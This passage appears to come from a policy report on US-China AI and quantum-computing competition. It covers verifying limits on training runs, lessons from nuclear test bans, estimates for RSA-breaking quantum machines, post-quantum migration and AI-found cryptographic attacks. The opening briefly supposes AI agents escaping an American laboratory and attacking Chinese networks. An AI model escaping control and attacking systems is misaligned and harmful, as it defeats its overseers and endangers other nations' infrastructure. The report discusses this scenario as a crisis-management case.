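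A hotline could help in an emergency that neither side intended, though it would not limit what either side does. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate. A prompt and credible explanation could prevent retaliation. The hotline will be useful only if governments admit to embarrassing accidents, and the two countries have a poor record of answering each other's calls. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to the American defence secretary.

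By December the talks had produced no limit on AI development. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

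### What inspectors could check

A limit on AI development would need some form of verification. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, considers a modest agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would provide warning without capping either country's progress.

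National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large data centres to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A technical body run by both countries would receive limited reports, compare them with lists of chips and other evidence, and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The governments would agree in advance what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

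Counting chips is the obvious starting point, because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and later visit data centres at random to check that the chips are where their owners say they are. A site with 100,000 advanced chips is also hard to hide, because it can use as much electricity as 100,000 American homes and needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see.

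The size of a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the time it spends calculating. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip launched in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, though in practice a large run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 100,000 chips need about a month to complete 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 chips need about ten months. Inspectors who know how many chips a site has and how long they were busy can therefore estimate the largest run it could have completed.

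Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. Engineers have proposed that chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later hand over a log of the training run, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the run to check whether the fingerprints matched. More advanced cryptographic methods might prove that a run stayed within the rules without revealing the model or its data. Daley warns that researchers have tested ways to limit such leaks on only six narrow tasks, and that nobody knows whether those methods would withstand a determined government.

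### What inspectors would miss

A small error in the count could hide a large project. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia and Huawei would together make about 7.4 million AI chips in 2026. If inspectors lost track of 1.4% of them, the missing chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Smugglers have reportedly moved billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips to China. A developer could also split a run among several companies or countries so that no single site crossed the threshold.

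Choosing the threshold is also difficult. In 2023 the Biden administration required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below that threshold. Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold less useful over time. If they became three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about a tenth as many in two years. A reasoning model can also perform better without a new training run if it uses more computing power to work out each answer.

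Research is even harder to inspect. A new algorithm may fit on a few pages, and a finished model with a trillion parameters fits on a hard drive or two. Amodei's embedded evaluators could see some of the work that counting chips would miss. But for this to reassure both governments, Beijing would have to trust American evaluators inside American companies, and Washington would have to trust the evaluators inside Chinese companies.

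The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that specialises in nuclear strategy, considers this whole approach mistaken. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on industry, energy and talent. Daley concedes that computing power is only a temporary indicator of what a model can do. The objection is stronger against permanent limits than against an arrangement for early warning, because a large training run still requires many chips and a lot of power, and inspectors could detect it before the model was finished.

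### Lessons from nuclear test bans

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreeing on how many inspections a ban on all nuclear tests would need. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have settled doubtful cases, but they would also have given spies an opportunity. According to Daley, each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a scientific calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty that the two countries signed with Britain that summer left out underground tests and covered only explosions in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect mostly from outside the other's territory.

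This suggests that limits are easiest to agree on when each side can check them by itself. For AI, these might be limits on building very large data centres. Limits on what happens inside them would need the kind of access that the superpowers could not agree on in 1963.

A later treaty resembles a limit on training runs more closely. In 1974 the superpowers agreed not to test bombs underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit, but many seismologists thought the officials had misread the signals, because shock waves travel more easily through the hard rock at the main Soviet test site. In 1988 each side let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty came into force in 1990, after negotiators agreed on better ways to check compliance. The superpowers thus took 16 years to settle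 how to measure a bomb's yield, which is a fixed physical quantity, whereas the computing power required for a dangerous model keeps changing.

Daley mainly argues that attempts to solve one verification problem can make another worse. Inspectors who check how a data centre uses its chips also learn how fast a country can expand its computing power and which sites do secret work. AI increases this exposure, because software that can detect a forbidden training run can also find other secrets in the same data. A government that fears spying will therefore restrict what it shares, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then demand even more intrusive inspections.

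During the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban raised doubts about whether secret nuclear tests could be detected. A country can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a very large cavity, which weakens the shock waves. This was hard to do, but opponents treated any chance of success as reason enough to reject a ban. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, some that expose real defects and others meant to prevent an agreement.

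To slow this cycle, Daley recommends designing inspections so that the inspected side can check exactly what information leaves the building. Daley also recommends that experts from rival countries test the methods together before their governments take firm positions. An international group of scientists began doing this for nuclear testing in 1976, and negotiators later built its ideas into the 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear tests. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* likewise argues that AI needs expert communities like those that developed nuclear safeguards. However, the test ban treaty came two decades after the scientists began their work, and it has still not come into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

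### Why quantum computing is different

The case for restraint applies poorly to a code-breaking quantum computer (CRQC), which would help the country that owned it and harm only the country whose messages it decrypted. Building one quickly also does not create a danger comparable to losing control of an AI system, because an error in a quantum calculation only produces a wrong answer.

Verification would also be extremely difficult. A CRQC might occupy a single building and, unlike a nuclear test, would produce no radioactive dust or seismic waves. It could decrypt messages its owner had already collected, so its use would leave no sign of an intrusion on the victims' computers. Inspectors could look for purchases of special refrigerators, lasers and control electronics, but competing designs need different equipment, and university and company laboratories buy much of it too. The best evidence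 would probably come from a spy, a defector, or a government that seemed to know things it could only have learned from encrypted messages.

A limit on the number of qubits would be easy to write down but, for these reasons, hard to enforce. It would also hold back machines for chemistry and materials research, because a computer large enough for some of that work might also be able to break codes. Governments could more plausibly agree on how to use such a machine, for instance by promising not to forge the digital signatures that protect software updates for hospitals or nuclear plants. They could not check the promise in advance, although victims might discover a forged update afterwards.

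A treaty is also less necessary here, because each country can protect its future messages by changing its encryption, without inspections or a rival's permission. This also avoids much of the security dilemma, since better encryption makes a rival's spying harder but does not threaten the rival's territory or secrets. No agreement could reliably make a rival delete the messages it has already collected, because it could keep a hidden copy.

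### The objection that a rival will cheat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspection system, and Western governments did not grasp the size of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. A country that restrained its AI development while a rival secretly expanded its own could fall far behind. The National Institute for Public Policy similarly complains that China benefits when others slow down while it tries to speed up.

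Supporters of restraint reply that the parties to an agreement only need to detect important violations early enough to respond. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar station that the Soviet Union was building in Siberia in violation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The station was not yet working, so the United States had time to protest, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and tore the station down. A hidden data centre would resemble the radar station in some ways, while secret research on algorithms would be more like the biological weapons programme.

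The reply is weaker for AI than for radar because violations must be caught before training is finished. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy it and hide the copies. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to markets. Countries could also keep their own chips and researchers ready to resume work. This would reduce what a country could gain by cheating, but it would also make the agreement easier to abandon.

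### The objection that leaders propose limits to keep their lead

Amodei says pacing should not sacrifice the United States' lead in AI, and he wants to keep export controls on chips while talking to China about safety. Anthropic has also argued that policymakers should tighten those controls now to "lock in" the American lead by 2028. The Chinese government could see a request to slow down on these terms as a request to stay behind the United States.

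China rejected a similar offer in 1963. It refused to sign the test ban treaty, which it denounced as a fraud meant to preserve the superpowers' nuclear monopoly, and tested its first bomb the following year.

But a limit that a leading power proposes for selfish reasons can still benefit other countries. The scholar Hedley Bull observed that the nuclear agreements of the 1960s and early 1970s helped the superpowers preserve their position and also made nuclear war less likely. Most countries without nuclear weapons accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because it assured them access to civilian nuclear technology and discouraged their neighbours from building bombs. By the same logic, China would be more likely to accept limits on AI if it received something in return, such as better access to chips or to methods for making models safe. Offering chips would require the United States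 to give up part of the lead that many American supporters of pacing want to protect.

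## When a quantum computer could break codes, and what its owner would gain

The time governments have to replace their encryption depends on how big a code-breaking quantum computer (CRQC) must be and how soon engineers can build one. The machine's value to its first owner also depends on how long old secrets stay useful.

### How Shor's algorithm finds factors

To break RSA, an attacker has to recover two large prime numbers from their product. Shor's algorithm does this indirectly, by finding a repeating pattern that ordinary arithmetic can then turn into the primes.

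To factor 15, one can start with a smaller number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and keep multiplying by 7, each time retaining only the remainder after division by 15. The results are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the sequence repeats. Its period is 4, so 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, and 15 divides 7⁴ − 1, which is 2,400. Because the period is even, 2,400 splits into (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Since 15 divides this product but neither 48 nor 50 alone, each must share a factor with 15. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15 is 5.

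Some starting numbers fail. With 14, the period is 2 and the same steps yield only 1 and 15. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, show that at least half of all starting numbers work, so a few attempts are enough.

The hard part is finding the period. RSA-2048, a common standard, uses a public number with 2,048 binary digits (617 decimal digits). The period is usually hundreds of digits long, so no ordinary computer could step through the pattern until it repeats. A quantum computer puts a set of qubits into a superposition of a huge range of exponents and calculates the remainder for all of them. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then cancels most of the amplitudes, leaving those at evenly spaced values, and the spacing reveals the period.

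For 15, eight qubits are enough, and they can represent 256 values. With a period of 4, the measurement gives 0, 64, 128 or 192, each with equal probability. Since 64/256 is 1/4 and 192/256 is 3/4, either result points to a period of 4. A result of 128 gives 1/2, which wrongly suggests a period of 2, and a result of 0 gives no information about the period. After either of these, the operator runs the machine again. An ordinary computer can check an answer in a fraction of a second.

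Elliptic-curve encryption relies on a different calculation with the same kind of hidden pattern, so a version of Shor's algorithm breaks it too.

### Why symmetric encryption is safer

Computers use RSA or elliptic curves mainly to agree on a key. They then encrypt the message with a symmetric cipher, in which both sides use the same key. The most common is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

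Nobody has found a repeating pattern in AES that Shor's algorithm could use. The best general quantum attack is to search through the keys, which takes roughly the square root of the number of steps an ordinary computer would need. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so the search takes about 2⁶⁴ steps. At a million steps a second, which is far faster than current designs could manage, that would take more than half a million years. A hundred machines sharing the search would finish only ten times sooner. American national security systems must use 256-bit keys, which would take about 2¹²⁸ steps to search, far too many to be feasible.

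### Estimates of the machine required

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019), the most cited early estimate for RSA-2048, put the requirement at 20 million superconducting qubits. It assumed a flat grid with each qubit connected only to its neighbours, and one error in every thousand operations. In 2025, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, by Google's Craig Gidney, reduced the requirement to less than a million qubits under the same hardware assumptions.

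Almost all of this reduction came from better algorithms and error correction. Error correction combines many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. The 2019 design needed about 6,200 logical qubits, and the 2025 design needs 1,399. The newer design does much of the arithmetic on thousands of small numbers, one after another, so it can reuse the same qubits, but this lengthens the running time to as much as a week.

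In November 2026, Sharma and Lau's *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* shortened that time. In Gidney's design, the machine reads a separate table for each small number, although every table uses the same address. Sharma and Lau let several numbers share one lookup, which roughly halves the number of the most resource-intensive operations. They estimate 2.7 days on just under a million physical qubits, or 16 hours on 3.2 million.

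Some designs need far fewer qubits because they assume different hardware. Pappalardo and colleagues put the number at 22,593 "cat" qubits. These superconducting qubits rarely suffer one of the two main kinds of error, so engineers have to correct only the other.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Type of qubit | Assumed error rate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting | 0.1% | 20 million | 8 hours |
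| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting | 0.1% | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | Cat | 0.05%, and almost no errors of the second kind | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Superconducting | 0.1% | Under 1 million | 2.7 days |
| Sharma and Lau, faster version | Superconducting | 0.1% | 3.2 million | 16 hours |

The cat-qubit figure needs the most caution. Most of its authors work for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds cat qubits, and they assume that a qubit would accidentally flip from 0 to 1 only about once a century, far less often than anyone has measured. If it flipped about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

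Even the standard assumption of a 0.1% error rate is optimistic for a large superconducting machine. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) repeated the calculation with error rates that laboratories have achieved. The resources typically needed to break RSA-2048 were several times higher, and the top of the plausible range was about forty times the bottom.

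#### Elliptic-curve keys

Elliptic-curve keys are an easier target because they are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength. In March 2026 a group led by Google researchers estimated that a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit key in minutes (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Earlier estimates were nearly twenty times higher. The group withheld the design but published a cryptographic proof that lets others confirm the design exists without seeing it.

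At the same time the company Oratomic estimated that 10,000 neutral-atom qubits would be enough, according to the web infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026). Lasers can move the atoms so that any two can interact, which allows error correction with only three or four physical qubits for each logical one. But neutral-atom machines are much slower than superconducting ones and would probably take far longer to break each key.

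### The machines that exist

In December 2024 Google reported that its 105-qubit Willow chip made fewer errors when engineers used more physical qubits to store one logical qubit. A year later the University of Science and Technology of China reported the same effect on its 107-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.2 chip, though errors fell more slowly as qubits were added. The United States and China have both built larger chips, including a 1,121-qubit IBM chip in 2023 and a 504-qubit Chinese chip in 2024, but neither chip has shown error correction of this quality.

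A superconducting machine able to break RSA-2048 would therefore need nearly ten thousand times as many qubits as Willow or Zuchongzhi 3.2. It would also need to be far more reliable. Willow's best logical qubit made an error about once every 700 rounds of correction while only storing information. *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026) calculates that breaking RSA-2048 would require an error rate below about one in five billion for the hardest type of operation.

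Other designs are closer on some measures but not all. In late 2025 the American company Quantinuum introduced a 98-qubit trapped-ion machine with an error rate slightly below 0.1%, which meets the usual assumption, but ions are slow and hard to assemble in large numbers. Physicists at the California Institute of Technology held 6,100 neutral atoms in place that year, not far short of Oratomic's 10,000, but did not run a large calculation on them. As Cloudflare points out, nobody has yet shown that any of the competing designs can grow to the necessary size.

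Forecasts differ accordingly. Arqit's *Two clocks* cites a survey of 26 experts, published in March 2026. Their answers put the chance of a CRQC at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. Arqit sells encryption products, but it did not conduct the survey. James Giordano forecasts 16 to 30 years. Google and Cloudflare have both set 2029 deadlines for changing their own encryption, and Cloudflare interprets Google's priorities as a sign that Google fears a CRQC as early as 2030.

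The companies' deadlines are better evidence of caution than of an imminent machine, since a firm that protects other people's data loses more by being late than by being early. But the trend in the estimates makes the longest forecasts less convincing. In March 2026 alone, two groups greatly reduced the estimated size of the machine needed to break elliptic-curve keys. Falling estimates cannot close the whole gap, because even Oratomic's design needs about a hundred times as many qubits as a machine like Quantinuum's. Engineers will also have to build much larger machines, and nobody knows how long that will take.

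### Harvest now, decrypt later

A spy agency with a tap on an undersea cable can record an entire encrypted conversation. The two computers first use public-key encryption to agree on a symmetric key, then encrypt their messages with that key. Shor's algorithm cannot break the symmetric cipher, but it can break the recorded key exchange and recover the key, which the agency can use to decrypt the rest of the conversation.

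An executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), warns of the risk of adversaries "collecting United States information now, and decrypting it later". The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published three months earlier, does not mention the practice. Marin Ivezic, a consultant on quantum security, speculates that they omitted it to avoid revealing what they know about foreign collection (Ivezic, *The U.S. Intelligence Community Just Put Quantum on Equal Footing with AI*, 2026). Ivezic admits that the public evidence consists of statements by intelligence agencies in several countries. Still, the practice adds little expense for an agency that already intercepts traffic, and the major powers very likely do it.

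#### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician who co-wrote the survey that Arqit cites, devised a test of whether an organisation has started changing its encryption early enough. The organisation adds the years its secrets must last to the years the change will take. If the total is greater than the number of years until a CRQC exists, some of its secrets will come out too soon.

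*Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* (Preneel, 2026) gives an example in which an organisation's data must stay secret for ten years, changing its encryption takes four, and a CRQC arrives in 2040. The organisation has to start the change in 2026 so that the last message it sends with the old encryption, in 2030, stops being sensitive by the time the CRQC arrives.

If the CRQC arrives in 2032 instead, the total exceeds the time available by eight years. Every message the organisation sent between 2022 and 2030 would still be sensitive when the machine could read it. Starting immediately would not protect the messages from 2022 to 2026, because anyone who wanted them may already have copied them.

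Governments are in a worse position because they need to keep secrets for longer. The United States keeps many classified records secret for 25 years, and parts of its national security systems may use the old encryption until 2033. A classified record sent in 2033 might need to stay secret until 2058, so a CRQC built before then could expose it.

The rule is more lenient for digital signatures. A signature forged after everyone has stopped trusting the old method is useless, so the years of secrecy required are close to zero. An organisation that needs four years to change its signatures could wait until 2028 if it knew that a CRQC would arrive in 2032. It cannot know this, and the inequality gives a definite answer only for a definite date. Based on the survey's figures, an organisation whose years of secrecy and years of migration add up to ten has roughly a one-in-three to one-in-two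 chance of being too late.

### Deadlines and progress

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued post-quantum standards in August 2024. One, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a key, and two others produce digital signatures. For almost two years afterward, most federal agencies had instructions to prepare but no firm deadline.

The executive order of June 2026 requires the government's most important civilian systems to use post-quantum cryptography for key agreement by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. It also calls for a rule that would require many contractors to comply by the end of 2030. Key agreement comes first because changing it protects new traffic from being harvested now and decrypted later. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), an instruction from the White House budget office, gives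 the remaining civilian systems until 2035. It says that progress "may yield a CRQC in the coming decade".

The Pentagon set similar dates for its own systems, with exceptions. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026* explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a separate schedule for national security systems, which allows until 2033 for cloud services, operating systems and some specialised devices. The Pentagon will not count a product as post-quantum if it protects secrets against quantum attack but still uses the old signatures. It also rejects quantum key distribution as a substitute for post-quantum cryptography, although China has built its longest secure networks around that technology.

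The switch to post-quantum encryption is furthest along on the web, where a browser update can reach millions of people overnight. Post-quantum key agreement protected 57.3% of all requests to Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). These figures are weak evidence of how far embassies, warships or power stations have switched.

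Signatures are harder to replace. A post-quantum signature under the main new standard is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve one, and replacing signatures also means replacing the chains of certificates that computers use to verify each other's identity. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, found in October 2026 that products for key agreement were shipping while those for signatures lagged (Ivezic, *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, 2026). In the same month NIST issued a roadmap to help organisations plan the transition (Dille, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*, 2026).

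Federal agencies have begun to test the new methods on old equipment. The General Services Administration has run post-quantum encryption on employees' identity cards, according to Johnson (2026) in *GSA says post-quantum work on PIV cards shows new encryption can work*. But Johnson also reports that officials don't fully know what encryption the government uses, and agencies cannot replace encryption they haven't located. Government certification of new encryption modules also takes about 18 months or longer. These obstacles leave little room for delay before the 2030 deadline.

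The European Union's 2025 roadmap asks member states to protect their most sensitive uses by the end of 2030 and as many others as feasible by 2035. Britain aims to complete its own transition by 2035. China is choosing its own algorithms, and its standards institute invited proposals from around the world in February 2025. Its decision may partly reflect distrust of American standards. With separate standards, a flaw in one country's algorithm would not necessarily expose the other's secrets.

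### AI as a code-breaker

Post-quantum cryptography protects against known attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a new attack without a quantum computer (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The attack effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that experts had examined for two years and that NIST was considering as a future standard.

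An attack that halves a cipher's strength from 128 bits to 64 cuts the number of steps needed to break it from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 18 quintillion.

The model took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to develop and verify the attack. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that people mainly managed the project and checked the calculations, with little expertise in cryptography. HAWK's designers, who include researchers at Leiden University, withdrew it from consideration the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no real system was at risk. Anthropic also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, but the full cipher remains secure.

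NIST's review exists to find such flaws, and people had broken earlier candidates too, one of them in about an hour on a laptop. HAWK relies on a different mathematical problem from the standards already in use, so its failure does not show that they are weak. But experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding a serious flaw that a model found in under three days. Confidence in any encryption scheme comes mostly from capable people having tried and failed to break it, and capable models have had much less time to try.

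AI has also helped researchers attack the old encryption. From 2020, the largest number publicly factored from a well-known list of RSA challenges had 829 bits. In September 2026 that record was broken twice in 16 days, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips. Weis concluded that any organisation with a large number of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old equipment still uses.

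This method is still far from breaking RSA-2048. By the standard formula for its difficulty, compared with an 896-bit key, a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work to break and a 2,048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much. Better software cannot make up that difference, though a new mathematical idea might.

Harvest now, decrypt later also threatens traffic protected by post-quantum encryption, because new mathematical attacks could break it. If someone finds a serious flaw in ML-KEM in 2035, an agency that has been recording traffic encrypted with it could read that traffic immediately. Organisations can guard against this by combining an older encryption method with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. OMB allows the practice but calls it "an intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". The Netherlands recommends combining older methods with any of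 three post-quantum ones for web connections, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*.

### What old messages are worth

The United States has already run one long campaign of this kind. During the 1940s it recorded hundreds of thousands of encrypted Soviet telegrams. Because Soviet clerks had used some secret keys twice, American codebreakers in a project called Venona were able to read all or part of about 3,000 messages over several decades. These helped expose Klaus Fuchs, who had passed the design of the atomic bomb to Moscow, and Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who spied for the Soviet Union.

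Venona was very valuable to counterintelligence but did not change the balance of power. The decrypted messages led investigators to Fuchs in 1949, around the time that the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which was too late to prevent the harm from his spying. Military orders are usually worthless within weeks, but the names of agents, the designs of weapons still in service and compromising facts about people who later become powerful keep their value for much longer. Recorded traffic may also contain passwords that still work, which is why Cloudflare tells organisations to change them after replacing their encryption.

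#### How much a first machine could read

The first CRQC would probably be slow. If each RSA-2048 key took 2.7 days to break, one machine could break about 135 a year. Its owner could still read a great deal of information, because some older systems protected years of traffic with a single RSA key.

Modern web connections are harder for a spy to read. The current security protocol, used for nearly 94% of the web traffic on Cloudflare's network, normally creates a new key for each session. Where it does not yet use post-quantum methods, it usually creates these keys with elliptic curves. A fast quantum computer that took ten minutes to break each key could read about 50,000 recorded sessions a year, fewer than a popular website handles in an hour. Its owner would have to choose sessions based on who contacted whom and when, without knowing what they had discussed.

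The owner of the first machine could therefore read almost any one recorded message that used the old encryption, but only a tiny fraction of such messages in total. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's claim that a quantum advantage would put "essentially all encrypted data" at risk does not fit that machine. Later machines would be faster and more numerous, but by then more organisations would have changed their encryption.

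### Why an owner might keep the machine secret

Preneel asks students whether an adversary would tell them if it had a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC). The adversary would have good reason to keep the machine secret, because rivals who knew about it would stop using the encryption it could break.

How the owner uses the machine may depend on its speed. Cloudflare expects the owner of a slow machine to attack a few long-lived keys, such as those that sign software, because each one gives lasting access. The owner of a fast machine might only read messages, to avoid detection. Reading recorded traffic leaves no trace, whereas the victim of a forged signature might discover the forgery and work out how it happened.

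Acting on the information can also reveal its source. During the Second World War, the Allies often sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy they had located by reading German messages, so that the Germans would think the plane had found it. An owner who took similar care would have to leave some valuable information unused.

A state laboratory is more likely to keep a working quantum computer secret than a listed company, which would want customers and investors to know that the billions it spent had produced a machine that worked. Researchers are already publishing less. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicted at the end of 2025 that experts would stop releasing detailed estimates of how to break deployed encryption, and within months Google and Oratomic had both withheld parts of their methods. Outsiders may therefore get less warning than the steady stream of papers since 2019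 suggests.

### How far new encryption shrinks the prize

Mosca's inequality also measures what the owner of a CRQC would gain. Suppose that a country finishes changing its encryption at the end of 2030 and that its secrets last ten years. A rival that builds a CRQC at the end of 2035 could read five years of messages that were still sensitive, those from 2026 to 2030. If the rival built it at the end of 2040, none of the messages would still be sensitive. If the secrets lasted 25 years, the 2035 machine would expose twenty years of sensitive messages, and some would stay sensitive until the end of 2055.

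The intelligence a CRQC could yield therefore loses value every year after a country changes its encryption, and the information most useful in a war loses value fastest. By the mid-2030s, the owner of the first CRQC might learn who had spied for a rival in 2025, but it could not read the rival's current orders if the rival had met its own deadlines. That would be a major success for an intelligence agency, but much less than the "irreversible strategic superiority" that the Commission's staff describe.

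The new encryption will protect governments' current traffic only if they finish switching to it. A system that supports the new encryption but still accepts the old can be tricked into using the old, so governments have to turn off the old methods and replace equipment that cannot run the new ones. If a quantum computer capable of breaking the old encryption arrived in 2030, before most governments had completed this work, its owner could read current diplomatic and military traffic as well as the encrypted messages it had already collected.

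A CRQC's owner can also get many of the same secrets through AI-assisted hacking, which can already take messages from a computer before it encrypts them or after it decrypts them. But hackers risk leaving evidence, and they cannot recover a conversation from 2020 that both sides have since deleted. A CRQC would be most useful for those conversations and against countries that had been slow to switch to quantum-resistant encryption. The United States and China have more money and expertise for that switch than most countries, so the first owner might learn more about smaller states than about its main rival.

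## What AI and quantum technology add to each other

AI already helps engineers run quantum computers, but no quantum computer has yet improved an AI system in practical use. AI also helps interpret quantum sensor readings, and some navigation systems that combine the two are already on sale. Nuclear strategists worry that AI and better sensors together could one day expose the submarines and mobile missiles on which second-strike capability depends.

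### How error correction works

Measuring a qubit ends its superposition, so engineers cannot check individual qubits for errors during a calculation. Instead, they compare groups of qubits.

In a simplified version with ordinary bits, a computer stores a 0 as 000, and each bit has a 1% chance of flipping. The computer checks whether the first two bits match and whether the last two match, without reading any single bit. If the first pair differs and the last pair matches, either the first bit has flipped or both of the others have. One flip is 99 times as likely as two, so the computer should correct the first bit.

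The surface code, the leading method for superconducting chips, spreads one logical qubit over a square grid of data qubits. Measure qubits sit between them, and each shows whether something has changed among the two to four data qubits next to it. A code's "distance" is the width of its grid, so a distance-7 code has 49 data qubits, along with 48 measure qubits. A superconducting chip repeats all the checks about a million times a second. A decoder, a program that runs on ordinary hardware, uses the results to work out whether the logical qubit has flipped.

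Conventional decoders look for the most likely simple set of errors that would explain the failed checks. They are less accurate when errors occur together, such as when neighbouring qubits disturb each other. A neural network can learn these patterns and estimate the probability that the logical qubit has flipped. Engineers train it on simulated experiments in which they know the right answer, then adjust it with data from the chip it will be used with.

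### What trained decoders have achieved

The best test of a trained decoder's value comes from Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, because researchers applied two decoders to the same experiment. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reports that the distance-7 logical qubit had an error in 0.143% of cycles with a neural network decoder and 0.171% with the best conventional decoder. The neural network therefore left about a sixth fewer errors. The researchers also used machine learning to tune the conventional decoder's settings.

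A code-breaking quantum computer would need a logical error rate below about one in ten billion, according to *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, 2025). If larger codes kept improving at the pace measured on Willow, reaching that rate would take about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit with the paper's neural-network decoder, and about 6,000 with the conventional decoder. Better physical qubits would reduce that number far more. In the paper's simulation of a chip with fewer physical errors, a distance-23 code reached the target with only 1,057 physical qubits per logical qubit.

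A decoder also has to keep up with the quantum chip, or unprocessed results pile up and the calculation stalls. Google's first neural decoder, AlphaQubit, took about 24 microseconds per cycle, according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), while a superconducting chip completes a cycle in about one microsecond. Senior and colleagues built a smaller version of AlphaQubit's successor that keeps pace up to distance 11, although in simulations it made about twice as many errors as the full version. *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (Gu, November 2026) describes a neural decoder that keeps pace at distance 19 on a single programmable chip. Earlier hardware decoders that can keep up with a quantum chip make about 240 times as many logical errors as this one.

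Chinese researchers have used a neural decoder to correct errors while an experiment was running. In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a distance-3 code on 17 qubits of a 66-qubit chip in Shenzhen. Their equipment read the checks, decoded them and sent back a correction in 550 billionths of a second, less than half the length of a cycle. The logical qubit had an error in 6.9% of cycles, compared with 7.2% when a conventional decoder analysed the data afterwards. That difference is within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that the neural decoder is more accurate. The error rate was also nearly 50 times Willow's, mostly because the code was smaller and the qubits were worse.

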